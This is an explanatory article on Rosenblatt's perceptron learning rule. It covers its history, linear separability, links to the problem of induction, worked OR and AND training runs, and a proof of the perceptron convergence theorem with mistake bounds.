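# Perceptron training: learning a rule from labelled examples by correcting errors

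## The problem: finding a rule from labelled examples

The perceptron learning rule is a procedure for fitting a simple classifier to examples whose correct answers are already known. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, developed it with others between 1958 and 1962. The procedure takes the examples one at a time and compares the classifier's answer with the correct one. Only if the two differ does it change the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its answer, to move the answer towards the correct one. This kind of learning is now called supervised learning. In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) judge that research in the decade after Rosenblatt's first work already had nearly all the ingredients of supervised learning.

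One of Rosenblatt's machines read images through a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors and sorted them into two classes. Suppose someone holds up cards in front of such a grid, each showing a square or a circle, and each sensor gives a 1 if the shape covers its centre and a 0 if not. Every picture is then a list of 400 numbers, and a program has to decide from that list whether the shape is a square or a circle. People can tell the two apart at a glance, but they cannot explain how they do it in terms of sensors.

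The rule is hard to write by hand. If the shapes are always eight sensors wide and always in the same place, the square covers 64 sensors and the circle covers 52 of the same 64, leaving three dark at each corner. A programmer could check those 12 corner sensors and answer "square" if more than six are on. But if the square moves four places to the right and four down, it covers only three of the 12, and the rule gives "circle". Counting all the lit sensors works wherever the shape lies, since 64 is more than 52, but it fails if some circles are ten sensors wide, because a circle of that size covers 80. The programmer could keep patching the rule, but would have to start again for triangles or for the letters of the alphabet. The alternative is to collect pictures, label each with the correct answer, and have a procedure find the rule.

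### Weights, threshold and score

An example is a list of numbers, called inputs, and its label is the correct answer, here +1 for a square and -1 for a circle. A weight is an adjustable number that sets how much one input counts towards the answer. The classifier multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds a level called the threshold. A negative weight makes an input count against +1.

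Both handwritten rules above have this form. The corner rule gives 12 sensors a weight of 1 and the other 388 a weight of 0, with a threshold of 6. The counting rule gives all 400 sensors a weight of 1, with a threshold of, say, 58. The rules are two settings of the same 401 numbers, the 400 weights and the threshold, and learning means finding a good setting from the examples.

It is convenient to treat the threshold as one more weight. Add to every example an extra input that is always 1, and give it a weight equal to minus the threshold. The weighted sum of all the inputs, including the extra one, is the score:

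w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀·1

The prediction is the sign of the score. Under the corner rule, w₀ is -6, so the square in its usual place scores 12 - 6 = 6 and the circle scores 0 - 6 = -6. A learning procedure now has only weights to adjust.

A hypothesis is the prediction rule that a setting of the weights defines. Different settings can define the same hypothesis. For example, doubling every weight doubles every score but changes no sign, so the predictions stay the same.

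### Linear separability

With two inputs instead of 400, each example can be plotted as a point on paper. If the weights are 2 and 1 and the threshold is 4, the score is 2x₁ + x₂ - 4. The points with a score of exactly 0 form a straight line through (2, 0) and (0, 4). The point (3, 1) lies on one side of the line, with a score of 3, and (1, 1) lies on the other, with a score of -1. Changing the threshold slides the line without turning it, changing the ratio of the two weights turns it, and reversing the sign of all three numbers swaps the +1 and -1 sides. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with 400 it becomes a flat surface that we can't picture, although the algebra stays the same.

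Labelled examples are linearly separable if some weight vector w classifies every one of them correctly, meaning that y(w·x) is greater than 0 for every example x with label y. If the examples are drawn on paper, with plus signs for the +1 examples and minus signs for the -1 examples, they are linearly separable when a straight line can separate all the pluses from all the minuses. A plus exactly halfway between two minuses makes this impossible, because any straight line with both minuses on one side also has every point between them on that side.

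Examples that look easy to a person can fail this test. For instance, no weights on the 400 sensors separate squares eight sensors wide from circles eight and ten sensors wide when the shapes can appear anywhere on the grid. If a classifier were always right, every square would have a weighted sum above the threshold, and every circle would have a sum no higher than the threshold. But a set of 80 squares whose positions form a ten-wide circle covers each sensor exactly as often as a set of 64 ten-wide circles whose positions form a square, so the weighted sums of the two sets have the same total. When the threshold is zero or positive, this is a contradiction, because the 80 squares must have a larger total than the 64 circles. When the threshold is negative, the same argument with 52 squares and 64 eight-wide circles gives the contradiction.

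Separability therefore depends on how the examples are turned into numbers. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) put a layer of cells between the sensors and the adjustable values. Each cell had its own threshold and random connections to the sensors, and learning changed only how strongly the cells acted on the response. The inputs, in the sense defined above, are then the outputs of these cells, so examples that no flat surface separates as raw sensor readings may be separable as cell outputs.

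### Inductive inference

If the examples are separable, usually many different weights classify all of them correctly. Suppose (3, 1) and (1, 4) have the label +1, and (1, 1) and (0, 2) have the label -1. The hypothesis "+1 if 2x₁ + x₂ is more than 4" gets all four right, and so does "+1 if x₁ + x₂ is more than 2.5". For a new point at (0, 3), the first gives -1 and the second gives +1, and the four examples give no basis for choosing between them.

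Choosing anyway is inductive inference, which means drawing a conclusion about unobserved cases from observed ones. The standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, is that bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, so the next piece that looks like it will too. In deduction, the conclusion only states what the premises already contain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example that if all human beings are mortal and Madonna is a human being, then Madonna must be mortal. The conclusion about bread goes beyond its premises, so it can be false even when they are all true. A classifier involves both. Calculating a picture's score from known weights is arithmetic, and so deduction, while using a thousand labelled pictures to find weights for pictures nobody has drawn yet is induction.

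In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify that step. He distinguished matters of fact from truths that thought alone can establish, such as that three times five is half of thirty. He argued that logic alone cannot prove that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. He argued that experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from past experience to new cases already assumes the resemblance. Hume accepted that people make such inferences and attributed them to custom or habit. Philosophers still disagree about whether his argument has an answer.

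We can train a classifier without settling that dispute, but the difficulty still arises in practice. Shalizi (1999), in the online notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction*, treats it as a fairly strong result that a learner with no initial restriction on its hypotheses makes no progress. The perceptron is severely restricted, because it can reach only hypotheses defined by a weighted sum and a threshold.

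Even with a restriction, a rule learned from old examples works on new examples only if the two are related. Rosenblatt analysed a case in which they are not. An experimenter makes 1,000 pictures by lighting random points on the grid, and arbitrarily assigns the first 500 to one response and the rest to another. According to Rosenblatt's equations, a perceptron can learn to do better than chance on these 1,000 pictures, but its chance of a correct answer on new random pictures stays at one half, because nothing connects the new pictures with the old. If each class instead consists of similar shapes, and pictures of the same class tend to activate the same cells, then by the same equations accuracy on new pictures becomes as good as on old ones after enough training.

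A method of induction counts as formal here if it is an explicit procedure for getting from data to a hypothesis and people can prove theorems about it. Many methods are not explicit enough to qualify. Hume, for example, drew up eight rules for judging causes and effects, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces in part. One is that when several different objects produce the same effect, the cause must be some quality they have in common. This is sound advice, but a person still has to decide what counts as a quality and where to look for it. The perceptron rule requires no such decisions once someone has chosen the inputs, the order of the examples and the starting weights, so two people who apply it by hand will get the same numbers.

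Theorems about the procedure do not refute Hume, though. A proof is deductive, so anything it establishes about new cases depends on a premise about how they relate to the old ones, and that premise has to come from outside the proof.

### Where the idea came from

The threshold unit is older than the learning rule. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, wanted to describe brain activity in symbolic logic. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) trethe nerve cell as a switch that either fires or does not. It fires when enough of its excitatory connections are active at once and no inhibitory connection is. A cell with two excitatory connections computes "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs only one. McCulloch and Pitts showed how to combine such cells into a net for any of a large class of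 logical expressions.

McCulloch and Pitts gave the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment and cold if it stays there longer. They wrote the two conditions as formulas and derived a net of cells that satisfies them. This method requires the theorist to know the wanted behaviour in advance and work back from it to the wiring, which nobody can do for the squares and circles. McCulloch and Pitts also assumed that the structure of the net doesn't change over time. They discussed learning as the formation of new connections between cells that are active together, but they proved that a fixed net containing loops can replace a net with changeable connections. They gave no rule for getting from labelled examples to a net.

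In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it more effective at doing so. Connections could then change with experience, but his proposal makes no use of a correct answer. The connection grows stronger because the two cells are active together, whether or not the resulting behaviour is right. According to Brown's history of the book's writing, *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (2020), Hebb did not regard the idea as new. He used it to build a theory of perception and thought based on "cell assemblies", groups of cells that such changes bind together.

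The theory was hard to test because Hebb had stated it in words and diagrams. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) simulated such nets on an IBM 704 computer. Cell assemblies formed from an unorganized net, but they did not yet behave as the theory required. The group proposed changes to both the theory and the simulation.

Rosenblatt found fault with both lines of work. He wrote that the logicians' brain models were "logical contrivances" for performing particular algorithms, and that they needed more exact wiring than any real nervous system has. He considered Hebb's group closer to biology but "less exact in their formulations", and complained that Hebb had never produced a model that could predict behaviour. Although Rosenblatt was a rival, Hebb partly agreed with him. Brown quotes notes from 1945 in which Hebb admits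 that his scheme "does not make specific predictions", and reports that Hebb later criticized the published theory for vagueness.

Rosenblatt's remedy was to keep the threshold cells, let experience change their influence, and replace logic with probability theory, which can handle a net whose wiring is known only in outline. Most of the systems in his 1958 paper strengthen the active cells during training whatever answer the machine would have given. The perceptron rule, which changes the weights only after an error, came in the years that followed.

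Rosenblatt's purpose throughout was to explain the brain. In an article for general readers in the summer of the same year, Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that the machine grew out of a search for the physical mechanisms behind human experience and intelligence. Other people have had to work out its place in the history of induction and its relation to later engineering. Three questions remain about the perceptron rule: how it works, whether it was the first formal method of inductive inference, and how it is related to the training of present-day neural networks. Working through a few examples by hand is enough to start on the first question.

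## Running the learning rule step by step

The perceptron rule needs only addition and multiplication, so anyone can run it with pencil and paper:

1. Code the two classes as the labels +1 and -1.
2. Add an input that is always 1 to every example, so that the rule learns the threshold like any other weight.
3. Set all the weights to zero.
4. Take the next example x, with label y, and work out its score w·x.
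5. Predict the sign of the score and compare it with y.
6. If the prediction is wrong, or the score is exactly zero, add y times x to the weights. Otherwise leave them alone.
7. Go on to the next example. After the last one, start again from the first, and stop when a whole pass has no error.

Steps 5 and 6 fit on one line, because y(w·x) is positive exactly when the score and the label have the same sign:

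if y(w·x) ≤ 0, then w ← w + yx

The arrow means the new weights replace the old ones. The rule adds the example to the weights if its label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is -1. Each weight changes by the size of its own input, so an input of 0 leaves its weight unchanged.

The most common way to use the rule on a fixed set of examples is to cycle through them until the perceptron classifies them all correctly, according to *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm* (Freund and Schapire, 1998). A theorem guarantees that the cycling ends if the examples are linearly separable.

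### What one correction does

After a correction, the same example has a new score. Multiplied by the label, it is

y((w + yx)·x) = y(w·x) + y²(x·x) = y(w·x) + |x|²

since y² is 1 for either label. The last term is the squared length of x, the sum of the squares of its inputs. It is at least 1 because of the constant input, so a correction always moves the score in the right direction. If all the inputs are 0 or 1, the squared length is the number of 1s. On the 400-sensor grid, a square that covers 64 sensors gains 65 from a correction, and a circle that covers 52 gains 53.

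One correction may be too small to put the example right. If y(w·x) was -100, a gain of 65 leaves it at -35, and the example isn't corrected again until its next turn. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, analysed both this procedure and one in which each correction is just large enough to bring the score past the required level. The operator of the Mark I, the machine with the 20-by-20 grid, used a method closer to the second procedure. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, instructed the operator to show a picture, let the machine respond, and flip a switch for each response unit that gave the wrong answer. Current then flowed to the motors that held the weights. The operator checked the response every few seconds and flipped the switch back once it was right, so slow checking led to over-correction.

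A correction also changes the scores of the other examples. For another example x′ with label y′,

y′((w + yx)·x′) = y′(w·x′) + yy′(x·x′)

The product x·x′ measures how much the two examples overlap. With inputs of 0 and 1, it counts the places where both have a 1. The overlap helps x′ if the labels agree and harms it if they differ, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Hardt and Recht point out that this is why it is not yet clear whether the procedure ever reaches a separating line.

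The same overlap lets the rule generalize to new cases. A correction on one square raises the score of every other square that shares inputs with it, including squares not yet shown. Rosenblatt called these overlaps, measured in shared cells, generalization coefficients.

### Logical OR in full

Logical OR is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. The examples are (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), where the first number is the constant input, and their labels are -1, +1, +1 and +1. The weights are (w₀, w₁, w₂), and the threshold is -w₀. Starting with all weights at 0 and taking the examples in this order, the rule makes nine corrections.

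| Correction | Pass | Example | Label | Score before | Weights after | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1,0,0) | -1 | 0 | (-1,0,0) | rises from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | (1,0,1) | +1 | -1 | (0,0,1) | falls from 1 to 0 |
| 3 | 1 | (1,1,0) | +1 | 0 | (1,1,1) | falls from 0 to -1 |
| 4 | 2 | (1,0,0) | -1 | 1 | (0,1,1) | rises from -1 to 0 |
| 5 | 3 | (1,0,0) | -1 | 0 | (-1,1,1) | rises from 0 to 1 |
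| 6 | 3 | (1,0,1) | +1 | 0 | (0,1,2) | falls from 1 to 0 |
| 7 | 4 | (1,0,0) | -1 | 0 | (-1,1,2) | rises from 0 to 1 |
| 8 | 4 | (1,1,0) | +1 | 0 | (0,2,2) | falls from 1 to 0 |
| 9 | 5 | (1,0,0) | -1 | 0 | (-1,2,2) | rises from 0 to 1 |

On the sixth pass the scores are -1, 1, 1 and 3. All four have the right sign, so training stops. The hypothesis is "+1 if 2x₁ + 2x₂ is more than 1".

Later corrections can undo earlier ones. Correction 1 gives (1,0,0) a score of -1, which is right, but corrections 2 and 3 raise the score to 0 and then to 1, so this example begins pass 2 further from the right answer than it was at the start. Correction 4 only lowers the score to 0, which still counts as an error. The weights w₁ and w₂ never fall, because the only example labelled -1 has zeros in both places. A solution needs a threshold above 0 and below both of these weights. The smallest whole-number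 solution has a threshold of 1 and two weights of 2, and the rule stops there.

Every correction on a +1 example lowers the threshold by 1, and every correction on a -1 example raises it by 1. After four corrections on +1 examples and five on -1 examples, the threshold is 1. Without the constant input, the rule could not learn OR, because (0,0) would score 0 whatever the weights were. Rosenblatt fixed the response unit's threshold at zero in his standard model, so he stated that a solution can exist only if every picture activates at least one cell.

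OR also shows why the rule changes the weights only after a wrong answer. Suppose it added yx for every example, whether the answer was right or wrong. Each pass would then add (2,2,2) to the weights, and at the end of every pass (1,0,0) would have a positive score, which is wrong. Rosenblatt proved more generally that training that ignores the machine's answers may fail to find a solution even when one exists. In his example, two pictures share a cell, and one appears ten times as often as the other. The frequent picture largely determines the shared cell's weight, and the machine ends up misclassifying the rare one.

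### The order of the examples

Training is guaranteed to end with any order in which every example keeps coming back, but the order affects how long it takes. All 24 orders of the four OR examples lead to the weights (-1,2,2). Training takes seven corrections if (1,1,1) comes before both (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), and nine otherwise.

With other data, the order of the examples also changes the hypothesis. Logical AND has the same inputs as OR, but only (1,1,1) has the label +1. In the order used above, the rule ends at (-4,3,2). If we swap the two middle examples, it ends at (-4,2,3). Both settings get all four examples right, but for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.6 the first gives a score of 0.2 and the second gives -0.2.

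Sorting the examples by class is a bad idea. Suppose 500 pictures of squares come before 500 pictures of circles. The first square scores zero, so the rule corrects it, and the weights become that square's inputs. Because of the constant input, each of the other 499 squares then scores at least 1, so none of them changes the weights on that pass.

Hardt and Recht draw an example at random at each step, so training doesn't depend on the original order of the examples. But an example may not come up for a long time, so a run without errors no longer proves that the perceptron classifies every example correctly, and this has to be checked separately. If the examples are shuffled before each pass instead, training can still stop after a full pass without errors. A fixed order lets another person repeat the calculation exactly.

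### The scale of the inputs

Each correction changes a weight by the size of its input, so the choice of units affects training. If one input is a person's age in years and another is income in dollars, a single correction may change the first weight by 40 and the second by 40,000. The score will then depend almost entirely on income for a while.

Multiplying every input by the same number, including the constant one, makes no difference when training starts from zero. The weights are multiplied by that number and the scores by its square, so no sign changes. Scaling the other inputs but leaving the constant at 1 does affect training. Suppose the two inputs of OR are 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1. The rule then needs only five corrections and ends at (-1,10,10), which gives +1 whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.1. This threshold is one hundredth of a full reading, so slight noise in a sensor that should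 read 0 could change the answer. In the original run, the threshold was halfway between off and on. Training was quicker with the scaled inputs, but the result is worse for most purposes, which is a reason to keep the inputs and the constant at similar sizes.

Another remedy is to divide each example, again including the constant input, by its length. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a score, so separable examples remain separable. Every correction then raises y(w·x) by exactly 1, and a large shape no longer moves the weights more than a small one.

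### A score of exactly zero, and asking for more than the right sign

Seven of the nine corrections for OR came at a score of exactly zero, so the treatment of zero matters. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines the sign of zero as zero, so a score of zero is an error for either label. Rosenblatt let the output at zero be either zero or indeterminate, and remarked that an oscillating physical unit would behave this way. If a score of zero counted as right for both labels, training from zero weights would never make a correction, because every example would score zero.

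A score of zero can also count as one of the classes. If it counts as -1, OR takes only four corrections and ends at the weights (0,1,1). However, the example (1,0,0) then scores zero and lies on the line, so any positive reading on either input, however small, would change the answer. Counting zero as an error takes five more corrections and moves the line away from this example.

Hardt and Recht go further and correct the weights whenever y(w·x) is less than 1. Rosenblatt's theorem also lets the experimenter require a score of any size. This helps because examples that are only just right keep pushing the line away. For OR, a required score of 1 changes nothing, because the inputs and therefore the scores are whole numbers, so any positive score is at least 1. A required score of 2 doubles the number of corrections to 18, and the weights end at (-2,4,4).

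These weights are exactly twice the earlier ones and define the same line. The margin is a distance. For these examples, it equals the smallest score, ignoring its sign, divided by the length of (w₁, w₂), and it is about 0.35 for both sets of weights. The rule met the higher requirement by making the weights larger, so the nine extra corrections did not increase the margin. With other data, the requirement can lead to a different line, but Hardt and Recht note that it has no real effect unless the procedure also penalizes large weights.

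### Why the size of the step does not matter

Many descriptions of the rule include a step size, a positive number η (the Greek letter eta) that multiplies each correction:

w ← w + ηyx

If training starts from zero, the step size η has no effect on the predictions. To see why, consider two runs that start with zero weights and use the same examples in the same order, one with step η and the other with step 1. If at some point the weights in the first run are η times those in the second, every score is also η times as large. Since η is positive, the scores have the same sign or are both zero, so both runs make the same errors. After an error, the second run moves from w to w + yx, and the first moves from ηw to ηw + ηyx, which is η(w + yx). The first run's weights are therefore still η times the second's. This relation holds at the start and each example preserves it, so it holds throughout.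 With a step of 0.1, OR still takes nine corrections, and the weights end at (-0.1, 0.2, 0.2).

Orabona concludes that we can think of the perceptron as always using the best possible step size, since every step size leads to the same mistakes. By contrast, the perceptron rule is closely related to methods that lower a loss by small steps, and in most of those a poor step size can ruin the training.

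The argument fails if the starting weights are nonzero. Starting from weights v with step η gives the same predictions as starting from v/η with step 1, so a small step gives the starting weights more influence. The argument also fails if the rule requires a minimum score, because that minimum does not shrink with the weights. With a required score of 1 and a step of one half, OR takes 18 corrections, the same as with a required score of 2 and a step of 1.

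### The weights as a record of errors

Nothing changes the weights except corrections, and each correction adds yx. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, use this to write the final weights as a sum over the errors. If training starts from zero, the final weights are the total of all the changes, which is the sum of label times input over every correction. In the OR run, the rule corrected (1,0,0) five times, (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) twice each, and (1,1,1) never. So

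-5(1,0,0) + 2(1,0,1) + 2(1,1,0) = (-1,2,2)

For the squares and circles, the weight on a sensor is the number of times a misclassified square covered it, minus the number of times a misclassified circle did. Someone could print the 400 weights as a picture to see where the past errors lay. An example that never caused an error has no effect on the weights. For example, removing (1,1,1) from the OR examples and training again gives the same nine corrections and the same weights.

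We can therefore calculate a prediction without using the weights. For each old example, we multiply the number of corrections by the label and by the overlap with the new example, then add the products to get the new example's score. In the OR case with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the overlap is 1 with (1,0,0) and 1.5 with each of (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), so the score is -5 + 3 + 3 = 1. The weights give the same result, -1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe a version of the algorithm that works this way throughout and stores only a count of errors for each example.

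The weights alone do not always show which corrections produced them. If (1,1,1) comes first and the other three examples follow in their usual order, the rule makes four corrections on (1,0,0) and one on each of the others, and still arrives at (-1,2,2). Different sets of corrections can give the same total here because (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) add up to the same vector as (1,0,0) and (1,1,1).

Rosenblatt proved that if any weights classify all the training examples correctly, then so do some weights that are a sum of multiples of those examples. Any weight vector is the sum of a vector of this form and a remainder at right angles to every example. The remainder adds zero to every example's score, so dropping it leaves the answers on those examples unchanged.

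## Knowing whether training will finish: the convergence theorem

In the OR run, some corrections undid earlier ones, yet training stopped after nine. The perceptron convergence theorem rules out an endless run whenever the examples are linearly separable, and it also limits the number of corrections. Suppose training starts from zero weights, every example has a length of at most R, and some line or plane separates the two classes with a margin of γ (the Greek letter gamma). Then the rule makes at most

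(R/γ)²

corrections, whatever the order of the examples and however often they come back. Learning theorists call such a ceiling a mistake bound.

### What the margin measures

If the weights v classify every example correctly, their margin is the smallest value of

y(v·x)/|v|

over all the examples. Dividing by |v|, the length of v, cancels the scale of the weights, so the result is the distance from the surface v·x = 0 to the nearest example. Different separators have different margins, and Hardt and Recht define the margin of a dataset as the largest that any separator achieves. The theorem is true for the margin of any separator, but the largest one gives the lowest ceiling. A finite list of separable examples always has a margin above zero, because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

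The constant input counts as a coordinate in both R and γ. The OR example (1,1,1) has a squared length of 3, although the point (1,1) on paper has a squared length of 2. The OR weights (-1,2,2) have a length of 3 and a smallest score of 1, ignoring signs, so γ is 1/3. The distance on paper, which uses only w₁ and w₂, was about 0.35. Published versions of the theorem often leave out this detail. For example, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) defines the classifier with a separate threshold but the margin without one, so the theorem covers a learned threshold only if x already includes the constant input.

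### The proof

Dividing a separator with margin γ by its own length gives a vector u of length 1 with y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example. The proof tracks two numbers during training, w·u, which measures how far the weights w extend in the direction of u, and |w|², the squared length of the weights.

A correction replaces w with w + yx, so w·u becomes

(w + yx)·u = w·u + y(x·u) ≥ w·u + γ

Each correction therefore adds at least γ. Since w·u starts at 0, it is at least Mγ after M corrections.

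The squared length expands like (a + b)² in school algebra:

|w + yx|² = |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|²

The rule makes a correction only when y(w·x) is zero or negative, so the middle term cannot increase the total. The last term is at most R². Each correction therefore adds at most R² to |w|². After M corrections, |w|² is at most MR², so |w| is at most R√M.

It remains to show that w·u can't be larger than |w|. Because u·u = 1,

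|w - (w·u)u|² = |w|² - 2(w·u)² + (w·u)² = |w|² - (w·u)²

The left side is a squared length, so it is never negative, and (w·u)² is at most |w|². Putting the pieces together gives

Mγ ≤ w·u ≤ |w| ≤ R√M

Dividing the two ends by γ√M gives √M ≤ R/γ, and squaring gives M ≤ (R/γ)². That completes the proof.

The left end grows in proportion to M and the right end only in proportion to the square root of M, so the left end would eventually reach the right end if corrections continued. For OR, where R² is 3 and γ is 1/3, both ends equal 9 after 27 corrections. A 28th correction would require w·u to be at least 9.33 and |w| to be at most 9.17, which is impossible.

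The limit on corrections also limits the number of passes through a fixed list, because every pass before the last contains at least one correction. Training therefore ends by pass (R/γ)² + 1. For OR, that is pass 28, and the actual run ended on pass 6.

### Finding the margin and checking the ceiling

We can find the largest margin by hand if we scale the weights so that the smallest y(w·x) is 1. The margin is then 1/|w|, so the best separator is the shortest w for which every y(w·x) is at least 1. The ceiling becomes R²|w|², the form Orabona uses.

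For OR, the example (1,0,0) requires w₀ to be at most -1. The examples (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) require w₀ + w₂ and w₀ + w₁ to be at least 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least 2. The shortest weights that meet these requirements are (-1,2,2), with a squared length of 9. The ceiling is therefore 3 × 9 = 27 corrections, and training actually made nine.

For AND, w₀ + w₁ + w₂ must be at least 1, while w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂ must be at most -1. Subtracting each of the last two conditions from the first shows that w₁ and w₂ must each be at least 2, so w₀ must be at most -3. The shortest weights are (-3,2,2), with a squared length of 9 + 4 + 4 = 17, so γ is 1/√17, or about 0.24. The ceiling is 3 × 17 = 51 corrections. Starting from zero weights and taking the examples in the same order as for OR, the rule makes 18 corrections. The table shows the four quantities from the proof after each pass.

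| Pass | Corrections so far (M) | Weights | Mγ | w·u | Length of w | R√M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0,1,1) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 5 | (-1,2,1) | 1.21 | 2.18 | 2.45 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 8 | (-2,2,1) | 1.94 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 10 | (-2,2,2) | 2.43 | 3.40 | 3.46 | 5.48 |
| 5 | 12 | (-2,3,2) | 2.91 | 3.88 | 4.12 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 15 | (-3,3,2) | 3.64 | 4.61 | 4.69 | 6.71 |
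| 7 | 17 | (-3,3,3) | 4.12 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 7.14 |
| 8 | 18 | (-4,3,2) | 4.37 | 5.34 | 5.39 | 7.35 |

The ninth pass has no errors. The numbers in each row increase from Mγ to R√M, as the proof requires.

The gap between the ceiling and the real count depends on the data. The next table adds four small cases, all run from zero weights with the examples in the order listed. The square and circle are the ones eight sensors wide that always appear in the same place on the grid.

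| Examples | R² | 1/γ² | Ceiling | Actual corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 3 | 9 | 27 | 9 |
| AND | 3 | 17 | 51 | 18 |
| OR with inputs of 0 or 10 | 201 | 1.08 | 217 | 5 |
| One square, one circle | 65 | 0.352 | 22 | 11 |
| One input: label -1 at -1, label +1 at 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One input: label -1 at 0, label +1 at 0.01 | 1.0001 | 40,001 | 40,005 | 20,003 |

With labels of -1 and 1, the upper bound is tight, so no formula that uses only R and γ can be lower in every case. But the bound is a poor predictor of the actual number of corrections. Enlarging the OR inputs raises the bound from 27 to 217, while the number of corrections falls from nine to five.

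In the original OR run, all the slack is in the length of the weights. The theorem allows a squared length of 27 after nine corrections, but it is actually 9, partly because the longest example, (1,1,1), never needed a correction. Until the last step of their proof, Mohri and Rostamizadeh keep the squared lengths of the corrected examples, which for OR add up to only 13 over the nine corrections. The remaining difference of 4 comes from the two corrections at which y(w·x) was -1 instead of 0, each of which lowered the total by 2.

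The position of the examples matters too. Suppose we add 10 to both OR inputs, so that each is 10 or 11. The points shift together, so their distance from the best line is still about 0.35. But the shortest suitable weights are now (-41,2,2), γ falls to about 0.024, and the ceiling on corrections rises to 410,427. Training also slows down, because every whole-number solution has a w₀ of -41 or lower and each correction changes w₀ by only 1. The rule therefore needs at least 41 corrections instead of nine. Subtracting each input's average from its values before training avoids this.

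### What the ceiling does and does not depend on

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. For the square and circle, 336 of the 400 sensors are always dark. A million more dark sensors would change neither R nor γ, and the rule would make the same 11 corrections. Extra inputs that are usually nonzero make the examples longer, which can increase R and raise the ceiling on corrections. They can also make the classes easier to separate, and Hardt and Recht note that a large margin becomes a less demanding requirement as the number of inputs grows.

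The number of examples does not appear in the bound either, though it affects the amount of work, since each pass checks them all. The bound also holds for a stream of examples that never repeats. It requires no assumption about where the examples come from, and Orabona proves it for an arbitrary sequence. Even an opponent who sees the current weights and always picks the hardest example can cause at most (R/γ)² errors.

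The opponent must keep to examples that one separator classifies correctly with margin γ. Without that condition, no learner has a limit on its number of mistakes. Suppose the input is a single number, 0 has the label -1 and 1 has the label +1. The opponent asks about the point halfway between them and says the learner's answer is wrong, whatever it is. The opponent then does the same with the point halfway between the nearest -1 and the nearest +1, and keeps repeating this step. Every answer is an error, yet some threshold always fits all the labels so far. The margin halves each time. Orabona credits Nick Littlestone with the general condition, published in 1988, under which a class of hypotheses allows a finite mistake bound.

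*On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (Novikoff, 1963) proves that the corrections come to an end from any starting weights. If the starting weights are v, then w·u starts no lower than -|v| and |w|² starts at |v|². The rule then makes at most (R/γ)² + 2|v|/γ corrections, which is 2|v|/γ more than the maximum for a zero start. The proof also covers training that requires the score y(w·x) to reach some positive level s. Each correction can then add up to 2s + R² to the squared length, so the maximum from a zero start is (2s + R²)/γ². For OR with a required score of 2, that maximum is 63, and the rule actually makes 18 corrections.

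Novikoff's report also helps to explain why the order of the examples changed the length of the OR run. He advised correcting on long examples that can replace several others. If one example, multiplied by its label, is the sum of two others multiplied by theirs, adding it once has the same effect as adding both. In the OR data, (1,1,1) is the sum of (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and -(1,0,0), so one correction on it replaces three, which accounts for the difference between the runs of nine corrections and those of seven.

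The theorem guarantees that training will find a separator, but not that the separator will have the largest margin. The OR run happened to end at the weights with the largest margin. The AND run ended at (-4,3,2), whose margin is 1/√29, about 0.19, while (-3,2,2) has a margin of about 0.24. Training stops at the first weights that get every example right, even if an example is very close to the line.

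The most serious limitation in practice is that γ is usually unknown, because calculating it requires a separator, which is what training is supposed to find. In the last row of the table, where the example at 0 is labelled -1 and the example at 0.01 is labelled +1, the rule gets both examples wrong on each of the first 10,001 passes. If the two examples were at exactly the same point, no separator would exist, and the rule would get both wrong on every pass forever. Someone who watched only the errors could not tell the two runs apart for more than 20,000 corrections. A run that has not stopped may need more time, or there may be no separator, in which case other methods are needed.

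Sometimes we know a separator in advance, though then there is little need to train. The handwritten corner rule for the fixed square and circle gives scores of 6 and -6, and its weights have a squared length of 48. Its γ² is therefore 36/48, or 0.75, and the ceiling is 65 ÷ 0.75, or about 86.7, so training will make at most 86 corrections.

### Who proved it

Many later works attribute the theorem to Albert Novikoff and date it to 1962. Novikoff, of the Stanford Research Institute, presented the proof in April 1962 at a symposium at the Brooklyn Polytechnic Institute, and the report of his talk is dated January 1963, so either year is defensible.

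Novikoff described the theorem as among the first that Rosenblatt and his collaborators proved, and one of the most often re-proved results in the field. His references include a report by Rosenblatt from February 1960 and two memoranda by R. D. Joseph, of the same laboratory, from May and July of that year. He wrote that some early statements of the theorem were so unclear that "reasonable men" doubted it. Rosenblatt (1961) issued *Principles of Neurodynamics* as a laboratory report in March 1961. According to the lecture notes *The Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, the 1962 book contains a version of the proof.

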